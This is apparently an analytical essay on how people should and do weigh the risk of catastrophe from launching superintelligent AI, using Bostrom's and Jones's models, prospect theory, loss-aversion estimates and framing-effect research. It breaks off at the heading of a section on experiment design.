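Bostrom says in a footnote that P can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die at launch. His simplest model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. For example, a machine might be certain to kill about 7.95 billion people and let the other 250 million live for 1,400 years each. The survivors would have slightly more years of life left between them than all 8.2 billion people have now, so the model narrowly favours switching the machine on, which most people would call mass murder.

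Bostrom could reply that if nobody knows who will survive, each person has a 3% chance of a very long life either way, so a self-interested person has no reason to prefer one gamble to the other. That is true, but it mostly shows that self-interest captures little of what matters in the choice. A person can understand her own odds and still refuse to switch on the machine. If she refuses because too many people would die, she should also refuse the original gamble, which has the same expected number of deaths and would probably leave no survivors.

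Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, though Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two are different. He says that taking this feeling into account could lower the acceptable risk. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) explains why this feeling could be reasonable. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of dying each year from ordinary causes and a 0.1% chance of dying because humanity goes extinct. If she cares only about herself, the two risks add up to 1.1%, and the cause makes no difference. If she cares about her family line, and births replace deaths, only the 0.1% risk of extinction threatens what she values.

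They also find that people who realise extinction is more likely have a reason to enjoy what they can now and invest less in the future, including in preventing extinction. Stronger warnings could therefore weaken the incentive to act on them, although this result comes from a model, not from observing how people behave.

Future generations are an even bigger omission. Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist and leaves an analysis that includes future people for later work. He notes that his earlier research found that very long delays could be justified if future people counted too. Counting only existing people still gives a stranger's life as much weight as one's own, so it isn't selfish. But existing people may want humanity to continue, and counting only their years of life leaves this out.

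Launching now saves about 250 million more of today's people than waiting ten years, but waiting adds 4.5 percentage points to the chance that humanity has a future. The two balance if losing all future generations is as bad as losing 250 million ÷ 0.045, or about 5.6 billion, present lives. Anyone who thinks it is worse should favour the delay.

This threshold is close to the one in the experiments by Schubert, Caviola and Faber. Someone who counts deaths and adds a loss for the missing future would find extinction "uniquely bad" only if they valued that future at more than 60% of the present population, or about 4.9 billion lives. Only around a fifth of British and American participants found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version. Concern for future generations therefore probably does not explain most of the 80% support for delay, unless Australians are very different or the survey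 prompted them to think about the future.

Bostrom thinks that people's wishes for others alive today may roughly cancel out, since a grandmother might want to wait for her grandchildren's sake while a grandson might want to hurry for hers. This is a fair reply about timing, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the 97% figure, because a parent who would take that gamble with her own life could still refuse to take it with her child's.

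Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery, but his calculation leaves out the patients' consent. Some people can also gain nothing even when the average gain is large. If the new medicine never reached a farmer in a poor country, he would bear the full risk for no extra years of life, so his break-even risk would be zero even if the global average were 97%.

Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least time to wait for a safer one. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour launching sooner. This is a serious objection to treating delay as harmless, but it depends on the worst off actually receiving the benefits. It is also a reason to ask them whether they would accept the risk of an earlier launch rather than assume that they would.

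In practice, a few political leaders and heads of AI companies may make the choice. *The Economics of p(doom)* suggests that these people are unusually willing to take existential risks, and that competition may push them to take more. If so, they could choose the level of risk that suits someone with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, when most people's is 2 or 3. In Jones's first model, with a 1% yearly risk, they would then accept a 33% chance of extinction on behalf of people who would accept 4% at most.

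## What do reference points and loss aversion predict?

The calculations by Bostrom, Jones, and Growiec and Prettner compare final outcomes, such as how long people live or how much they consume. In these models, it makes no difference whether someone with 40 years left sees 60 years as a bonus or as something she already counts on, but in real choices it often does. In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, the situation they compare outcomes with. Two people could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about the gamble because one compares its outcomes with the life she has and the other with the life AI might give her.

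### Prospect theory

Expected value multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and prospect theory changes both parts of that product. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, give formulas for each. The value of a change x from the reference point is

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain, and

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss.

Because the exponent is below 1, each extra unit matters slightly less than the one before. A gain of 40 years is worth only 1.84 times as much as a gain of 20. The loss-aversion factor makes a loss count 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size.

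The second formula turns a stated probability p into a decision weight, which is how much that probability counts in the choice:

w(p) = p^c ÷ (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c),

where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. It gives these weights:

| Stated probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 18.6% | 17.0% |
| 50% | 42.1% | 45.4% |
| 90% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
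| 99% | 91.2% | 94.5% |

The overall value of a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss is the value of the gain times its weight, plus the value of the loss times its weight. If the total is above zero, the theory predicts that a person will accept the gamble.

The numbers in the formulas are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three hours choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money. From these choices, Tversky and Kahneman worked out which sure amount a student considered as good or as bad as each gamble. Four of the median answers show the main pattern:

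| Gamble | Expected value | Equivalent sure amount |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of gaining $100 | $95 | $78 |
| 5% chance of gaining $100 | $5 | $14 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 |

The students would accept a sure amount smaller than the average value of a likely gain, and would pay more than the average cost of an unlikely loss to avoid it. But they took risks to pursue an unlikely gain or avoid a likely loss. All four tendencies appeared in 22 of the 25 students. They wanted a possible gain of $202 before they would accept a coin flip that could lose them $100.

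For someone who expects a long and comfortable life, an AI catastrophe is an unlikely but enormous loss, so the theory predicts caution. Someone who sees ageing and death as a nearly certain loss, and AI as a possible way out, fits the third row of the table more closely.

### The same gamble from two reference points

Suppose a person has 40 years left to live. If an AI launch succeeds, she will live for 60 more years, and if it fails, she will die at once. In terms of expected years of life, the launch breaks even for her at a 33% risk of catastrophe, as in Bostrom's model.

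Now suppose she counts from her present 40 years. Success is a gain of 20 and catastrophe is a loss of 40. At a 10% risk, the two sides are:

- **Gain:** w(0.9) × 20^0.88 = 0.712 × 13.96 = 9.9
- **Loss:** w(0.1) × 2.25 × 40^0.88 = 0.170 × 2.25 × 25.69 = 9.8

They almost cancel, so her break-even risk is just above 10%. Adding the parts of the theory one at a time shows where the fall from 33% comes from:

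| Parts included | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| None (expected years) | 33% |
| Losses count 2.25 times as much | 18% |
| The same, and extra years matter slightly less | 19% |
| The same, and decision weights replace probabilities | 10% |

Loss aversion and probability weighting each nearly halve the risk she would accept. She gives a 10% chance of death a weight of 17% and a 90% chance of success a weight of only 71%.

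If she has instead come to think of the 60 years as hers, refusing the launch means a certain loss of 20 years. Accepting means a chance P of losing all 60 and otherwise losing nothing. She breaks even when

w(P) × 2.25 × 60^0.88 = 2.25 × 20^0.88.

Everything is now a loss, so the loss-aversion factor cancels. The equation holds when w(P) is 0.38, which corresponds to a risk of about 38%. That risk is above 33% because losing 60 years feels slightly less than three times as bad as losing 20.

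At a 20% risk, the theory therefore predicts that she will refuse if her reference point is 40 more years of life and accept if it is 60, even though the possible outcomes are the same in both cases (0, 40 or 60 more years).

These percentages are only illustrative. The students chose between hypothetical gambles of up to $400, and people may not treat years of life the way they treat dollars. The formulas also behave oddly with very large prizes. If success gave her 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's main case, someone counting from 40 would break even at a risk of about 97.5%, slightly higher than the 97% from expected years. This happens because the formulas overweight the small chance of success, as people who buy lottery tickets do, and because the prize is 34 times the stake, which far outweighs a loss-aversion factor of 2.25. It is hard to believe that many people would accept a 97% chance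 of dying tomorrow for any number of extra centuries.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Critics of AI development, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Roman Yampolskiy, have compared it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this comparison is misplaced and instead compares developing AI to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease who can otherwise expect to live only several more months. The surgery might kill her, but if it works, she gets many more years in better health.

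A roulette player is healthy, and the only threat to him is the gun he has chosen to pick up, so he naturally measures gains and losses from the life he already has. The heart patient is already losing her life, so she is more likely to measure them from the healthy life she could have after the operation. One bullet in six chambers is a 17% risk, which lies between the two break-even points of 10% and 38%. If the prize is 20 extra years, prospect theory predicts that a person will refuse this risk if she uses the player's reference point and accept it if she uses the patient's.

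But the surgery comparison also contains an argument. Bostrom points out that people who forgo superintelligence will still die of disease and old age. He writes that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", reversing the title of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that calls for a global ban. Someone who had compared the launch with a life free of danger has a good reason to reconsider. If she changes her mind, that isn't a framing effect in the strict sense, because the comparison has added a fact she was leaving out.

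Whether the patient is a fair stand-in for everyone else depends on how many years AI would add. Going from 40 remaining years to 1,400 multiplies a person's remaining life by 35, as it would for a patient with six months left who could live another 17 years. On Bostrom's assumptions, then, a desperate patient is about the right comparison. If AI added only 20 years, a better comparison would be a healthy 40-year-old considering an optional operation that would let her live to 100 instead of 80. Most surgeons would want the risk of death from such an operation to be very low.

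To find out how much of the comparison's effect comes from the reference point, researchers could give everyone in an experiment the same facts: 40 years of life without AI, 60 if it succeeds, and a given chance of death. One randomly assigned group would also read about the patient, and another about the roulette player. Because both groups would have been told that people die without AI too, forgetting this couldn't explain any difference between them.

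### How strong is loss aversion?

The 10% result depends on a factor estimated from 25 students in the early 1990s, and researchers have disputed it ever since. In *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, Gal and Rucker (2017) argue that social scientists have kept believing in loss aversion despite evidence against it. They also argue, as does the economist Jason Collins in *The case against loss aversion*, that inertia can explain some of the same behaviour. A person who won't swap a mug for a pen of equal value may see no reason to bother, even if losing the mug would hurt no more than gaining the pen would please.

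Other psychologists accepted part of the criticism. Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, call Gal and Rucker's conclusion overstated but their overall message worthwhile. *The Loss of Loss Aversion: Paying Attention to Reference Points* (2018), a reply to Gal and Rucker, argues that the status quo isn't always a neutral point and that people may use several reference points at once. In the life-years example, a person could then count from both 40 and 60 and feel torn.

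In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues gave the choices from the 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries and found strong support for prospect theory as a whole. The results held for 94% of the items and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between them, though some effects were weaker than in the original. The 1979 choices tested six other departures from expected utility, such as people's tendency to overweight guaranteed outcomes and small probabilities. They did not measure how much more a loss counts than a gain, so the replication is consistent with a ratio below 2.25.

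Estimates of the factor itself vary. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares this with two earlier and smaller meta-analyses. Neumann and Böckenholt got 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model, from 33 studies of how consumers choose brands. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart got 1.31 from 17 studies of gambles that could win or lose money. The last column shows the break-even risk for the person who counts from 40 years, with the rest of the theory unchanged:

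| Source of the factor | Loss-aversion factor | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 2.25 | 10% |
| Brown and colleagues | 1.955 | 12% |
| Neumann and Böckenholt | 1.49 to 1.73 | 14% to 17% |
| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart | 1.31 | 20% |
| No loss aversion | 1 | 26% |

The figure from Brown and colleagues is based on by far the most evidence, and using it instead of 2.25 hardly changes the result. Even without loss aversion, the reference point would matter, because the break-even risk would be 26% with a reference point of 40 and 38% with a reference point of 60.

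A more serious problem is that the factor seems to depend on how researchers measure it. In experiments by Walasek and Stewart, people appeared loss-averse when possible gains went up to $40 and possible losses only up to $20, but not when the two ranges were the same. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, describes a similar result. A 2022 paper reproduced an earlier finding of loss aversion with the original method, but found none for small amounts in five studies of 2,001 people that presented gains and losses symmetrically.

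Chapman and colleagues (2024) found that about a quarter of college-aged laboratory participants gave more weight to gains than to losses, a much smaller share than in their other samples. Estimates from students may therefore overstate the general public's loss aversion. These findings also concern small gains and losses, so they don't show how people weigh their own deaths.

### Why would half of people refuse a 1% risk?

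About half of the Australians in Noetel's survey refused 20 extra years of life at a 1% risk of catastrophe. Prospect theory predicts more caution than a calculation of expected years does, but far less than the survey found. Someone whose reference point is 40 more years of life would refuse at a 1% risk only if losses counted about 12.5 times as much as gains. That is more than five times Tversky and Kahneman's estimate, and half the population would have to weigh losses that heavily.

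Their weighting formula may be part of the reason, since they claim a reasonably good fit only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. They warn that people may find very small probabilities "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether". The students they tested considered a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as a certain loss of $14, or 3.5 times the expected loss. When the possible loss was $200, the ratio was only 1.5. A much worse outcome might raise the weight further, but with a loss-aversion factor of 2.25, a person would have to give the 1% risk a weight of 22% before she refused, and the formula gives it only 4%.

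It is more likely that many respondents were weighing something besides their own years of life. The table shows how far each explanation would have to go, on its own, to make someone indifferent at a 1% risk:

| What would have to be true | Expected years | Prospect theory, counting from 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses count this many times as much as gains | 49.5 | 12.5 |
| Catastrophe is as bad as losing this many years of her own life | 1,980 | 280 |
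| She thinks the chance of getting the extra 20 years is only | 2% | 8% |

Concern for other people could explain the extra badness in the second row, but only if it adds more to the loss than to the gain. A mother might refuse the gamble because her two children could die, but each of them could also gain 20 years. If she weighs their gains and losses as she weighs her own, both sides of the gamble grow in proportion and her break-even risk doesn't change. To lower that risk, her concern must include a loss that the gain doesn't match, such as the end of her family line or of humanity. She may also object to gambling with her children's lives at all.

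She would have to regard the catastrophe as about 50 times as bad as losing her own 40 years if she considered only expected years, but only seven times as bad under prospect theory. Many parents would probably regard it as more than seven times as bad.

Partial doubt about the benefit can also be enough for refusal. Someone whose reference point is 40 years should refuse if she thinks her chance of getting the extra 20 is less than about 8%, even if she accepts the 1% risk as stated.

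Other respondents may refuse to make the trade at all. Most people wouldn't name a price for selling a child, and they would think less of anyone who did. Psychologists call commitments like this sacred or protected values. If respondents see the survival of humanity this way, a larger benefit won't persuade them, and offering 40 extra years instead of 20 may seem like a bigger bribe. But a strict rule against any risk of extinction is hard to follow consistently, because pandemic research and nuclear deterrence carry some risk too. Many people who say "never" would probably make exceptions if someone pointed this out.

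An experiment could separate these explanations because they lead to different predictions. If people refuse mainly because they don't believe in the benefit, refusals should fall sharply once they find it credible. If they are protecting a sacred value, making the benefit more credible or larger should make little difference. If they object to gambling with other people's lives, they should accept more risk when a catastrophe would kill only volunteers.

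Uncertainty about the odds may also matter. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes people who dislike bad outcomes from people who dislike not knowing the probabilities. The Australian question stated a risk of 1%, but respondents who had heard other figures may not have trusted it.

### Is refusing the safe option?

Status quo bias is a preference for the current state of affairs that goes beyond its merits. Loss aversion can produce it, because most changes bring both gains and losses and the losses count more. In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to check for it. If someone thinks that changing something in one direction would be bad, the test is to ask her whether changing it in the opposite direction would be bad too. If she says yes, she should explain why the present level is the best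 one. If she can't, status quo bias is a likely explanation for her view.

To apply the test to the Australian offer, imagine that people already expect to live for another 60 years but face a single 1% risk of catastrophe. Their government can remove the risk if everyone gives up 20 years of life. Someone who rejects this deal, and who also rejects a 1% risk in return for 20 extra years, prefers whichever situation she starts in. Under the test, she needs to give a reason for that preference, and she may have a good one. She might think that creating a danger is worse than tolerating one, or that no government should take 20 years from people who haven't agreed.

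The test is harder to apply to the pace of AI because the status quo is unclear. A person with status quo bias could support a pause because it keeps today's technology as it is, or oppose one because it interrupts what companies are already doing. Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly, so they are not attached to the current pace.

Bostrom argues that refusing or delaying superintelligence is also a gamble, partly because he expects the danger from other powerful technologies to grow. A life expectancy of 40 years is an average, and some people who have it will die next year, so it is a mistake to assume 40 safe years without AI.

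This mistake could make a large difference, because people value certainty so highly. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate this with an example by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both cases, choosing the chance at $5 million means giving up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, but in the first case it also means giving up certainty.

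Prospect theory's weights have the same feature. Raising the risk of a loss from zero to 1% adds 4 percentage points of weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 1. A person who thinks humanity is otherwise safe should therefore mind an extra 1% risk from AI about four times as much as someone who already expects a 10% chance of disaster from war or disease. If so, warnings about pandemics and nuclear weapons could make people more willing to accept risks from AI.

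Still, delay differs from launch because the survivors of a ten-year delay can decide to launch later, while extinction would leave nobody to decide anything. A person who chooses delay to keep that option isn't showing status quo bias, though she should weigh the permanent loss of those who die in the meantime.

### People who already expect a loss

If reference points matter, people who are losing something should judge the AI gamble differently from people who are comfortable. For example, a man might expect to live another 20 years until a doctor tells him he has two. A successful launch would give him back the 20 years, and a failed one would kill him at once.

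| How he judges the gamble | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| Expected years | 90% |
| Prospect theory, counting from the 2 years he has | 84% |
| Prospect theory, counting from the 20 years he expected | 98% |

All three figures are high because he has so little to lose. Finding greater acceptance among gravely ill people would therefore not confirm prospect theory, since expected value predicts the same thing. A better test would compare people with the same prognosis. Prospect theory predicts that people who have just been diagnosed, and whose reference point is still the life they had planned, will accept more risk than those who have come to terms with the diagnosis.

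Predictions about work are more complicated because a person's reference point can change. Suppose a translator earns $60,000 a year and is sure that AI will cut this to $30,000. She can accept the lower income or back a risky policy with an even chance of restoring her old income or leaving her with nothing. If her reference point is $60,000, she faces a certain loss of $30,000 or a 50% chance of losing $60,000, and prospect theory predicts that she will gamble. A few years later, once $30,000 feels normal, the same policy offers equal chances of gaining or losing $30,000, and the theory predicts that she will turn it down.

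But if she thinks a pause would save her job, then continued AI development threatens her with a loss, and loss aversion should lead her to support the pause. Fear of unemployment could therefore push people towards caution or recklessness, depending on whether they think the loss can still be avoided. The ABC poll's question about AI eliminating many jobs doesn't show how many people expected to lose their own, or whether they thought anyone could prevent it.

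A theory that can explain both reactions after the fact may not predict which one will occur. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that "no formal theory of framing is available", so researchers can't use their equations to determine which reference point a person will use. To make a prediction about AI, researchers would have to establish the reference point before offering the gamble, for example by asking people how long they expect to live and what income they consider normal. The Australian survey, as Noetel reports it, presented the 20 years as a bonus, so it can't show whether people who already counted on those years would have accepted more risk. The predictions here remain inferences from choices about money.

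## Does a 90% chance of survival sound better than a 10% chance of death?

Sometimes a few words are enough to move a person's reference point and change her choice. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at two North American universities to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 read about lives saved, and another group of 155 read about deaths:

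| Version | Sure option | Gamble | Chose sure option | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | "200 people will be saved" | One-in-three chance of saving all 600, two-in-three chance of saving nobody | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | "400 people will die" | One-in-three chance that nobody dies, two-in-three chance that all 600 die | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of 600 people live, 400 die, so both versions describe the same two programmes. But support for the sure option was 50 percentage points lower in the version about deaths. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of these students would have chosen the other programme if they had read the other version. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

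Tversky and Kahneman explain this reversal by the shape of the value function. Saving 200 people feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so people prefer the sure gain to the gamble. Losing 400 feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, so they gamble to avoid the sure loss.

### Surgery or radiation

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) tested wording on a choice that doctors and patients really face. They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some participants read how many patients out of 100 would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would be dead:

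| Stage | Alive, surgery | Alive, radiation | Dead, surgery | Dead, radiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 77 | 32 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 22 | 66 | 78 |

Surgery kills more patients than radiation at the start but leaves more alive after five years. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% of people chose radiation when the outcomes were described as survival rates, and 44% when they were described as death rates. They think that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero looks like a bigger improvement than raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%.

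Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, report a smaller shift for the same study, with the share choosing surgery falling from 75% to 58%. Tversky and Kahneman's figures cover fewer than 600 of the 1,153 participants, so the two accounts probably draw on different parts of the study. The study also varied whether participants knew the names of the treatments and what kind of data they saw.

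The framing effect was at least as large among experienced physicians as among patients. A teaching page, *Puzzle: Surgery or Radiation*, reports that 84% of doctors chose surgery when they read that the one-month survival rate was 90%, compared with 50% when they read that mortality was 10%. But the page is a secondary source, and it calls the participants surgeons, while the original study calls them physicians.

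Survival wording had opposite effects in these two studies. It made students favour the safe programme against the disease, but it made people who imagined having lung cancer more willing to choose the treatment that could kill them at once. Predicting how people will react to "a 90% chance of survival" from AI requires deciding which of the two choices AI resembles.

Bad arithmetic may also partly explain the surgery result. Macchi and Zulato noticed that the deaths are running totals, so the 32 people who have died after a year include the 10 who died during treatment. A reader who adds the figures gets 10 + 32 + 66 = 108 deaths from surgery and 101 from radiation, which makes surgery look worse in the long run, although it is better.

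They gave 180 Italian students either the original running totals or a version that listed only new deaths ("22 more", then "34 more"). With the running totals, 64% chose surgery in the survival version and 22% in the mortality version. With the clearer figures, the shares were 73% and 71%, a difference of one person between two groups of 45. In a follow-up with 430 people, who all read the mortality version, 52% of those given the running totals said the numbers were wrong, compared with 11% of those who saw only new deaths.

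This is good evidence that confusion caused much of the shift in Italy. But groups of 45 are too small to rule out an effect that remains once people understand the figures. The true difference in the clearer version could easily be 15 or 20 points, about as large as the shift Macchi and Zulato report for the original study.

Wording may also matter less when the illness is real. Siminoff and Fetting, in *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions*, followed 100 breast cancer patients who were deciding on further treatment, and found no significant link between how physicians described the outcomes and which treatment patients chose. But the physicians tended to describe outcomes in similar ways, so the study had little variation in wording to test. Patients can also ask questions and take advice, unlike survey respondents.

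### How large are these effects?

Psychologists distinguish three ways of changing a description without changing the facts. Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, collects evidence on each:

- **Risky-choice framing** describes a sure option and a gamble as gains or as losses, as in the disease problem.
- **Attribute framing** describes one feature of one thing positively or negatively. Shoppers might read that beef is 80% lean or that it is 20% fat.
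- **Goal framing** stresses either what people gain by doing something or what they lose by not doing it. A clinic might write that screening helps to catch cancer early, or that people who skip it may find out too late.

Researchers usually measure the size of an effect with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two groups by the typical spread within them. A d of 0.60 is roughly equivalent to 36% of one group and 64% of the other choosing an option, and a d of 0.10 to 47.5% and 52.5%.

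| Kind | Evidence | Size (d or similar) |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choice | Meta-analysis of over 100 studies, 1998 | 0.31 |
| Risky choice | Extended meta-analysis, corrected for unpublished results, 2018 | 0.52 |
| Risky choice | Many Labs, a project that reported every replication whatever the result | 0.60 |
| Risky choice | Over 100,000 people in 49 countries | 0.61 |
| Attribute | Meta-analysis of 25 studies on food | 0.47 |
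| Goal | Meta-analyses of persuasive messages | About 0.10 |

Risky-choice framing is clearly robust, though usually weaker than in the original experiment. In more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem, 63% of people chose the sure gain and 41% chose the sure loss. That 22-point gap is less than half the 50-point gap that Tversky and Kahneman found. A later project by DeKay and colleagues varied almost everything about the problem, including the odds, the number of lives, and whether people, animals, crops or money were at stake. The average effect was about 26 points, which could mean that about 74% of people would give the same answer to both versions.

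Researchers have also had little success finding people who resist the framing effect. Being good with numbers makes little difference, and a habit of careful thinking doesn't consistently help.

The evidence for attribute framing is mostly positive but thinner, and nobody seems to have combined all of it. In the food studies, positive wording strongly improved what people thought of a product (0.82) but hardly changed what they intended to do (0.05). The effect also shrinks or disappears once people have tasted the product, but people can't experience extinction before judging its risk.

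Another meta-analysis, *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, covers 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and finds an average framing effect of 0.50 on judgments of right and wrong. It also finds signs that studies with weak results went unpublished, and correcting for this lowers the average. Many people may see the risk from AI more as a moral question than as a personal bet, so this meta-analysis could be a better guide to their reactions than research on ground beef.

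Goal framing has very little effect. One review in Kühberger's survey covered 24 randomised trials on cancer prevention and screening. Messages about losses somewhat increased screening in the short run, but whether messages described gains or losses had no effect on attitudes or intentions.

### Do the two wordings really say the same thing?

A framing effect looks irrational only if both descriptions mean the same thing. A friend who says she has three chairs may have four, but say three because she knows you need three. In the same way, "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be saved. The sure programme might then save 250 or 300 people, which is better than a gamble that saves 200 on average. "400 people will die" can mean that at least 400 will die, which makes the sure programme worse than the gamble. Someone who reads the sentences this way can choose the sure option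 in one version and the gamble in the other without contradicting herself.

The gamble has no such gap, because its description covers both success and failure. Researchers can remove the gap from the sure option by stating that 200 people will be saved and 400 will not. The two numbers add up to 600, so neither can mean "at least". Kühberger reports that this made the framing effect disappear, both in his own research and in a 2001 experiment by James Druckman. It also disappeared when Kühberger left the sure option alone and deleted the bad half of the gamble, which made both options equally incomplete.

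For some years, it looked as if the most famous result in this field might come from incomplete descriptions of the options. DeKay and Dou (2024) tested this much more thoroughly in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly from Mismatched Option Descriptions*. They compared nine descriptions written in terms of gains with nine written in terms of losses, making 81 comparisons. Each description gave good news, bad news or both. Leaving out different pieces of information could strengthen, remove or reverse the effect. But a considerable effect remained after they balanced the descriptions, and it appeared even when both options were described in full.

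Only 97 people had chosen between complete options, so DeKay (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,697 Americans who closely resembled the national population. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* reports that wording still affected the choices of the 477 people given complete options. The objection therefore explains only part of the classic effect.

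Another reply to the charge of irrationality is that a speaker's choice of words can carry information about the speaker. Kühberger describes research by Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, who argue that people tend to mention whichever quantity is higher than they expected. For example, a cup that was empty a minute ago is "half full". If an AI developer talks about a 90% chance of survival, a listener might reasonably infer that the developer expected worse and considers 90% good news. Someone who trusts the speaker may be right to use that information, but relying on it would be less wise when the speaker has something to sell.

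### Survival and death wordings for AI

If a new AI system will either kill everyone or harm nobody, a 10% chance that everyone dies is the same as a 90% chance that everyone survives. "There is a 90% chance that humanity comes through" is less precise because it could include a disaster that some people survive. It also sounds as if the danger has already passed.

Each kind of framing makes a different prediction about AI:

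| Kind | Survival or gain wording | Death or loss wording | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | The launch has a 90% chance that everyone survives | The launch has a 10% chance that everyone dies | People rate the launch as safer after the survival wording |
| Risky choice | If we delay, 7.6 billion people will live to see the launch | If we delay, 620 million people will die waiting | Survival wording favours delay, death wording favours launching now |
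| Goal | Pausing would keep humanity safe | Failing to pause would put humanity in danger | Little or no difference |

The risky-choice example takes its figures for a ten-year delay from Bostrom's accounting. If the alternative is to launch now with a 5% chance that everyone dies, the choice has the same structure as the disease problem, because people can either accept a certain loss of some lives or gamble with all of them. If the usual effect carries over, an advocate of delay should talk about the people who will live, and an advocate of launching now should talk about the deaths. For the simpler question in the first row, each should do the opposite.

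That simpler question has no option that saves some people and lets others die. The sure option in the disease problem saves 200 people and loses 400, so it can be described as either a gain or a loss. If the AI system is not launched, it kills nobody, and that can be described as a loss only by counting other deaths, such as those from diseases that AI might cure.

Fuzzy-trace theory, which Kühberger also reviews, implies that wording shouldn't matter here. It holds that people reduce numbers to a simple gist. In the disease problem, they prefer "some people live" to "some people live or nobody does", but they prefer "some people die or nobody does" to "some people die". In the AI case, refusing means "everyone lives" or "nobody dies", and people should prefer these to "everyone lives or nobody does" and "nobody dies or everyone does". On survival alone, they should therefore refuse under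 both wordings, and only the benefits could persuade them to accept.

Prospect theory predicts that survival wording makes a risk modestly more acceptable. Under the 1992 formulas, a 90% chance of a gain has a weight of 71%, so going from certain survival to a 90% chance loses about 29% of the value of everyone surviving. A 10% chance that everyone dies has a weight of 17%, which the loss-aversion factor of 2.25 raises to 38%. The benefits would therefore need to be about a third larger to make up for the risk under the death wording than under the survival wording. This is only a rough guide, since Tversky and Kahneman warn that their value function "may not apply to ruinous losses".

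The surgery study is the closer parallel because it also compares a 10% chance of immediate death with no such chance, and offers survivors a longer life. It too suggests that survival wording increases acceptance. But McNeil's participants were asked to imagine that they had cancer and would probably die within five years whatever they chose, so healthy people considering an AI launch have more to lose.

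People who answer a question about extinction could be among the victims themselves, unlike the students who chose a programme for 600 strangers, but this may not change the framing effect much. McNeil and colleagues asked people to imagine their own deaths and still found a framing effect. Mayiwar's study of professionals, *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (2025), used framing tasks and found almost no difference between choosing for oneself and choosing for others.

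The difference in the number of lives is harder to dismiss. The largest number in DeKay and colleagues' project was 6,000, less than a millionth of the world's population. *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect* finds that the framing effect is smaller at extreme probabilities, such as 1% or 99%, than at moderate ones. Wording may therefore matter less for a 1% risk of extinction, like the one in the Australian survey, than for the one-in-three chance in the disease problem.

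In the disease problem, people were told to assume that the odds were exact scientific estimates. Nobody can honestly say the same of estimates of AI risk, and a respondent who thinks the 10% is a guess may ignore both the number and how it is worded.

In their 1981 paper, Tversky and Kahneman also describe an unpublished study of a vaccine that cuts the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine more attractive when it was described as fully protecting against one of two equally likely virus strains than when it was described as working in half of all cases. An AI safeguard that halves the risk of catastrophe might likewise win more support if its backers say that it eliminates one of two equally likely dangers, such as engineered pandemics. That description could be true, but half of the original risk would remain.

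### What an experiment on AI would need

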